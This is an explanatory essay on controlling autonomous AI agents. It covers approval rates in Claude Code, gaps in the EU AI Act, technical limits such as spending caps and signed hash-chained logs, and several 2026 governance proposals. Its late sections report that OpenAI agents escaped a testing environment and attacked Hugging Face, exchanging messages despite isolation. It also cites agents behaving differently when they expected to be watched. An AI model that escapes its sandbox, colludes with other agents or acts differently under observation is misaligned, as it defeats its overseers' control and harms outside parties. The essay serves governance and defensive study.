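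Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, many of them in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, reports that people approved 93% of such requests. This figure, like a loan officer's override rate, doesn't show whether they refused the right ones. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

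However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that they let the agent work alone and stepped in when something seemed unusual. That is a sensible use of limited attention, at least for programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of their work. It offers much less protection when an agent can make an irreversible payment in one second. The longest uninterrupted sessions also lasted more than forty minutes, enough time for an agent to take many actions.

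Software can approve some actions in place of a person. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that can block an action without asking the user. The software developer Simon Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they tire of it. But he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of harmful actions.

### Does the AI Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act applies to agents but fits them badly, because it assumes stable products, behaviour that people can follow, and clear roles for the companies involved.

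Providers classify their systems before sale, largely by intended use, but an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions that a customer gives it later. An agent that can only suggest prices becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to the company's bank account. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses a five-level scale on which higher levels mean less human involvement. It places agents for businesses at level 1 or 2 as designed but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

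The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes there is a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so experts could disagree about almost every decision without any of them being wrong.

The Act's oversight article calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody specified in advance what should trigger it, and nobody would have listed a promise to wear a blue blazer. Restoring an earlier state also requires that there be one to return to. The shop's owner could stop the agent and reset its prices, but customers would keep the cubes they already had.

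Responsibility is also divided among companies. The makers of an agent's tools usually count as neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves much of their cooperation to contracts. Companies must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to the AI. Establishing that link is hard if the model, a search tool and the customer's settings each contributed and different companies hold the records.

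The best reply is that the Act is less rigid than this suggests. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks continuously, and the voluntary Code of Practice asks model providers to test models as agents, with tools and over many steps. Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code's signatories must always assess. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. Even while people are using a system, authorities can have access to it cut off if it is dangerous. A stop button is also useful even if it can't reverse an agent's last action, because it prevents further ones.

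That reply works fairly well for agents in lending or hiring and for those built on the most advanced models, but it does little for ordinary agents. Running an office shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rules on oversight and logging would not apply to it. The original provider also has no duty to help a customer who turns an agent into a high-risk system if it clearly specified that the agent should not be adapted that way. The Code mentions ways to identify and monitor agents but does not require any of them. Companies that use ordinary agents therefore have to set most of the limits themselves.

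### Limits built into the software

A company can enforce some limits technically, so that the agent can't exceed them regardless of its instructions or what a customer tells it. The company could do this for the office shop in five steps.

The first is to restrict the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to other systems. The shop agent needs a key to the price list and the stock records, but not to the payroll. A customer might still persuade it to hire a guard, but it couldn't pay the guard. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent no access to any payment interface, so it always had to ask a person before buying something.

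The payment system can also cap spending. If the cap is $200 a day and somebody checks the accounts weekly, the agent can lose at most $1,400 between checks. The cap has to cover every way the agent can give money away. The supervising agent cut discounts but tripled refunds, so a cap on discounts alone would have missed much of the loss.

Human approval can then be required only for irreversible actions. If 24 of the 1,200 daily actions are irreversible and each gets five minutes, the review takes two hours instead of ten, and the reviewer has ten times as long for each case. Someone has to sort the actions first, and some are hard to classify. A price change looks reversible, for example, but a sale at the wrong price may not be.

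The fourth step is to give the agent an identifier, a label that shows other companies which agent they are dealing with and whom it acts for. A supplier that receives an order for live fish could then check with the owner or block that agent. An identifier doesn't prevent the agent from placing a bad order, and it helps only if other programs can't copy it.

Finally, the system can keep a signed record of the agent's actions. A digital signature shows who made an entry. To reveal later changes, the system also calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the code before it:

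hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its code changes, and the codes after it no longer match. To remove an embarrassing sale undetected, the owner would also have to replace every later code without anyone noticing. But the codes can't be used to detect an action that bypassed the recording system, because it has no entry.

### Proposals from 2026

Several papers from 2026 combine these limits into complete systems. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) would require an agent to collect independent evidence before it takes a high-risk action. For example, a programming agent would need such evidence before releasing a new version of a company's software to customers.

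1. The agent announces the release to a control program, which returns a random reference number and a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks separate services for the test results, the reviews by colleagues and a security scan. Each service signs its answer together with the reference number and an expiry time.
3. The control program checks the signatures, numbers and times, and makes sure nothing is missing. The agent can't forge an answer because it doesn't have the services' signing keys.
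4. The control program applies a fixed rule, such as at least two approvals and no serious security flaws. If the evidence satisfies the rule, it releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permit to do so. Otherwise it refuses, and either way it records the decision.

The reference number stops the agent from reusing last week's test results, and the expiry time limits how old the evidence can be. The same method could require a check for drug interactions and a valid licence before an agent prescribes medicine.

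*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that intercepts an agent's every action and every message to another agent. The program checks who is trying to do what to which resource against a set of written rules. It refuses a request if the rules don't expressly permit it or if the program itself fails. The rules can also require something of the agent after an action. For example, a rule can allow an agent to install software on condition that it notifies the head of security by a deadline, and the program raises an alarm if it doesn't.

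In preliminary measurements, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. At that speed, 1,200 checks would take less than 12 seconds, compared with ten hours for a person. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the software only applies a rule that people have already written, while the person has to form a judgement.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) combines the agent's formal permissions, its owner's rules and a description of the action from the website where it will take place, then applies the strictest result. Suppose the shop agent has permission to refund up to $100, and its owner wants to review anything above $50. A refund of $30 goes through, one of $70 waits for the owner's approval, and one of $150 fails even if the owner approves it, because approval doesn't extend the permission. The owner can revoke the permission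 of an agent that runs for months, and every action produces a signed receipt listing the versions of the rules that applied.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes gradually giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. A person would have to approve high-risk actions and those in which the system has low confidence. Fixed rules would settle clear cases, while a language model could assess ambiguous ones. Joshi and colleagues deliberately exclude the language model from the verdict. Their rules will give the same answer every time but may not fit an unusual case. A model can take the circumstances into account, but it may share the agent's blind spots, as the shop's CEO did.

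| Proposal | Main limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Signed evidence before a high-risk action | Proof of concept, with worked examples from software releases and prescribing |
| Joshi and colleagues | Written rules for every action and message | Prototype timed on one machine, with simulated checks of credentials |
| Kaul and colleagues | The strictest of three sets of rules | A system design and a framework for testing it |
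| Cheng and colleagues | Approval thresholds that change with experience | An illustrative email agent, neither in commercial use nor part of an experiment |

Individual parts, such as digital signatures, have a long record in computer security. No one yet knows whether the combinations would prevent many accidents in a working business. Each extra check also takes time and engineering work, so it may be worth adding for a prescription but not for a can of cola.

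### What the limits cannot judge

A technical limit enforces the rule people wrote, even a bad one. If the shop's owner sets a minimum price of 50 cents for a cube that cost $20, the software will allow a loss of $19.50.

Signed evidence can also be false. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that the control program verifies who signed a statement, not whether it is true. If a hospital's records are missing an allergy, the records system will still sign the incomplete record. The facts may also change between the check and the action. A short expiry time reduces that risk but does not remove it.

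A harmful plan may consist of steps that are each permitted. An agent might have valid reasons to read a customer list, write a summary and send an email, but together these actions could leak the list to a competitor. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the model would not prevent this, and suggests human review of unusual patterns. Kaul and colleagues exclude attacks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, so their system would need other protection against them.

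Limits on action also do nothing about harmful inaction. A spending cap would not have detected that the shop agent passed up $85 by ignoring the offer for the soft drink. Similarly, a cap can stop an agent that handles loans from lending too much, but it can't stop the agent from refusing a good borrower, because a refusal spends no money.

People may also loosen the limits over time. Joshi and colleagues relay an account from financial companies in which staff gradually relaxed the confirmation requirement for systems that had begun as cautious trials. These systems eventually had far more power than their oversight was meant for, although nobody had decided that they should. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records which version of the rules applied to each decision, so an investigator could at least find out when a rule changed.

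### The attack on Hugging Face

The testing environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 was also a technical limit. Soares calls the attack on Hugging Face the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Early accounts described a single agent, but METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

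The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. Reliable identifiers might have shortened that delay, but only if the agents had kept acting through channels that attached those identifiers.

More monitoring might not have been enough, since an agent can evade it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected people to be watching but behaved differently otherwise.

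American lawmakers responded by proposing that developers build in a kill switch, Soares reports. A switch would help developers stop an attack they know about, but OpenAI did not discover what its agents were doing until a week after this attack had ended. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained at the end of July that Europe had responded with silence. The European Commission requested information later.

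### Standards without legal force

Outsiders can't easily tell which agents have good limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented the technical and safety features of 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. According to a summary of the study by Human–AI Coevolution, most developers share little information about safety or evaluations. A customer choosing between two agents may therefore be unable to compare how often each exceeds its instructions. The index can draw attention to missing information but can't require developers to provide it.

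The American standards agency NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that standards for agents are still being written. NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and doesn't prescribe how software should block an action. A joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies is more specific and recommends that companies check their rules at every action, not only when an agent starts. The advisory is also voluntary, but a company that ignored it might find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

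Banks have even less guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued guidance on the risks of banks' models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, though under the guidance each bank remains responsible for governing the excluded systems. A bank that replaces its scoring model with an agent therefore loses the guidance that covered the model and has to work out the agent's controls itself.
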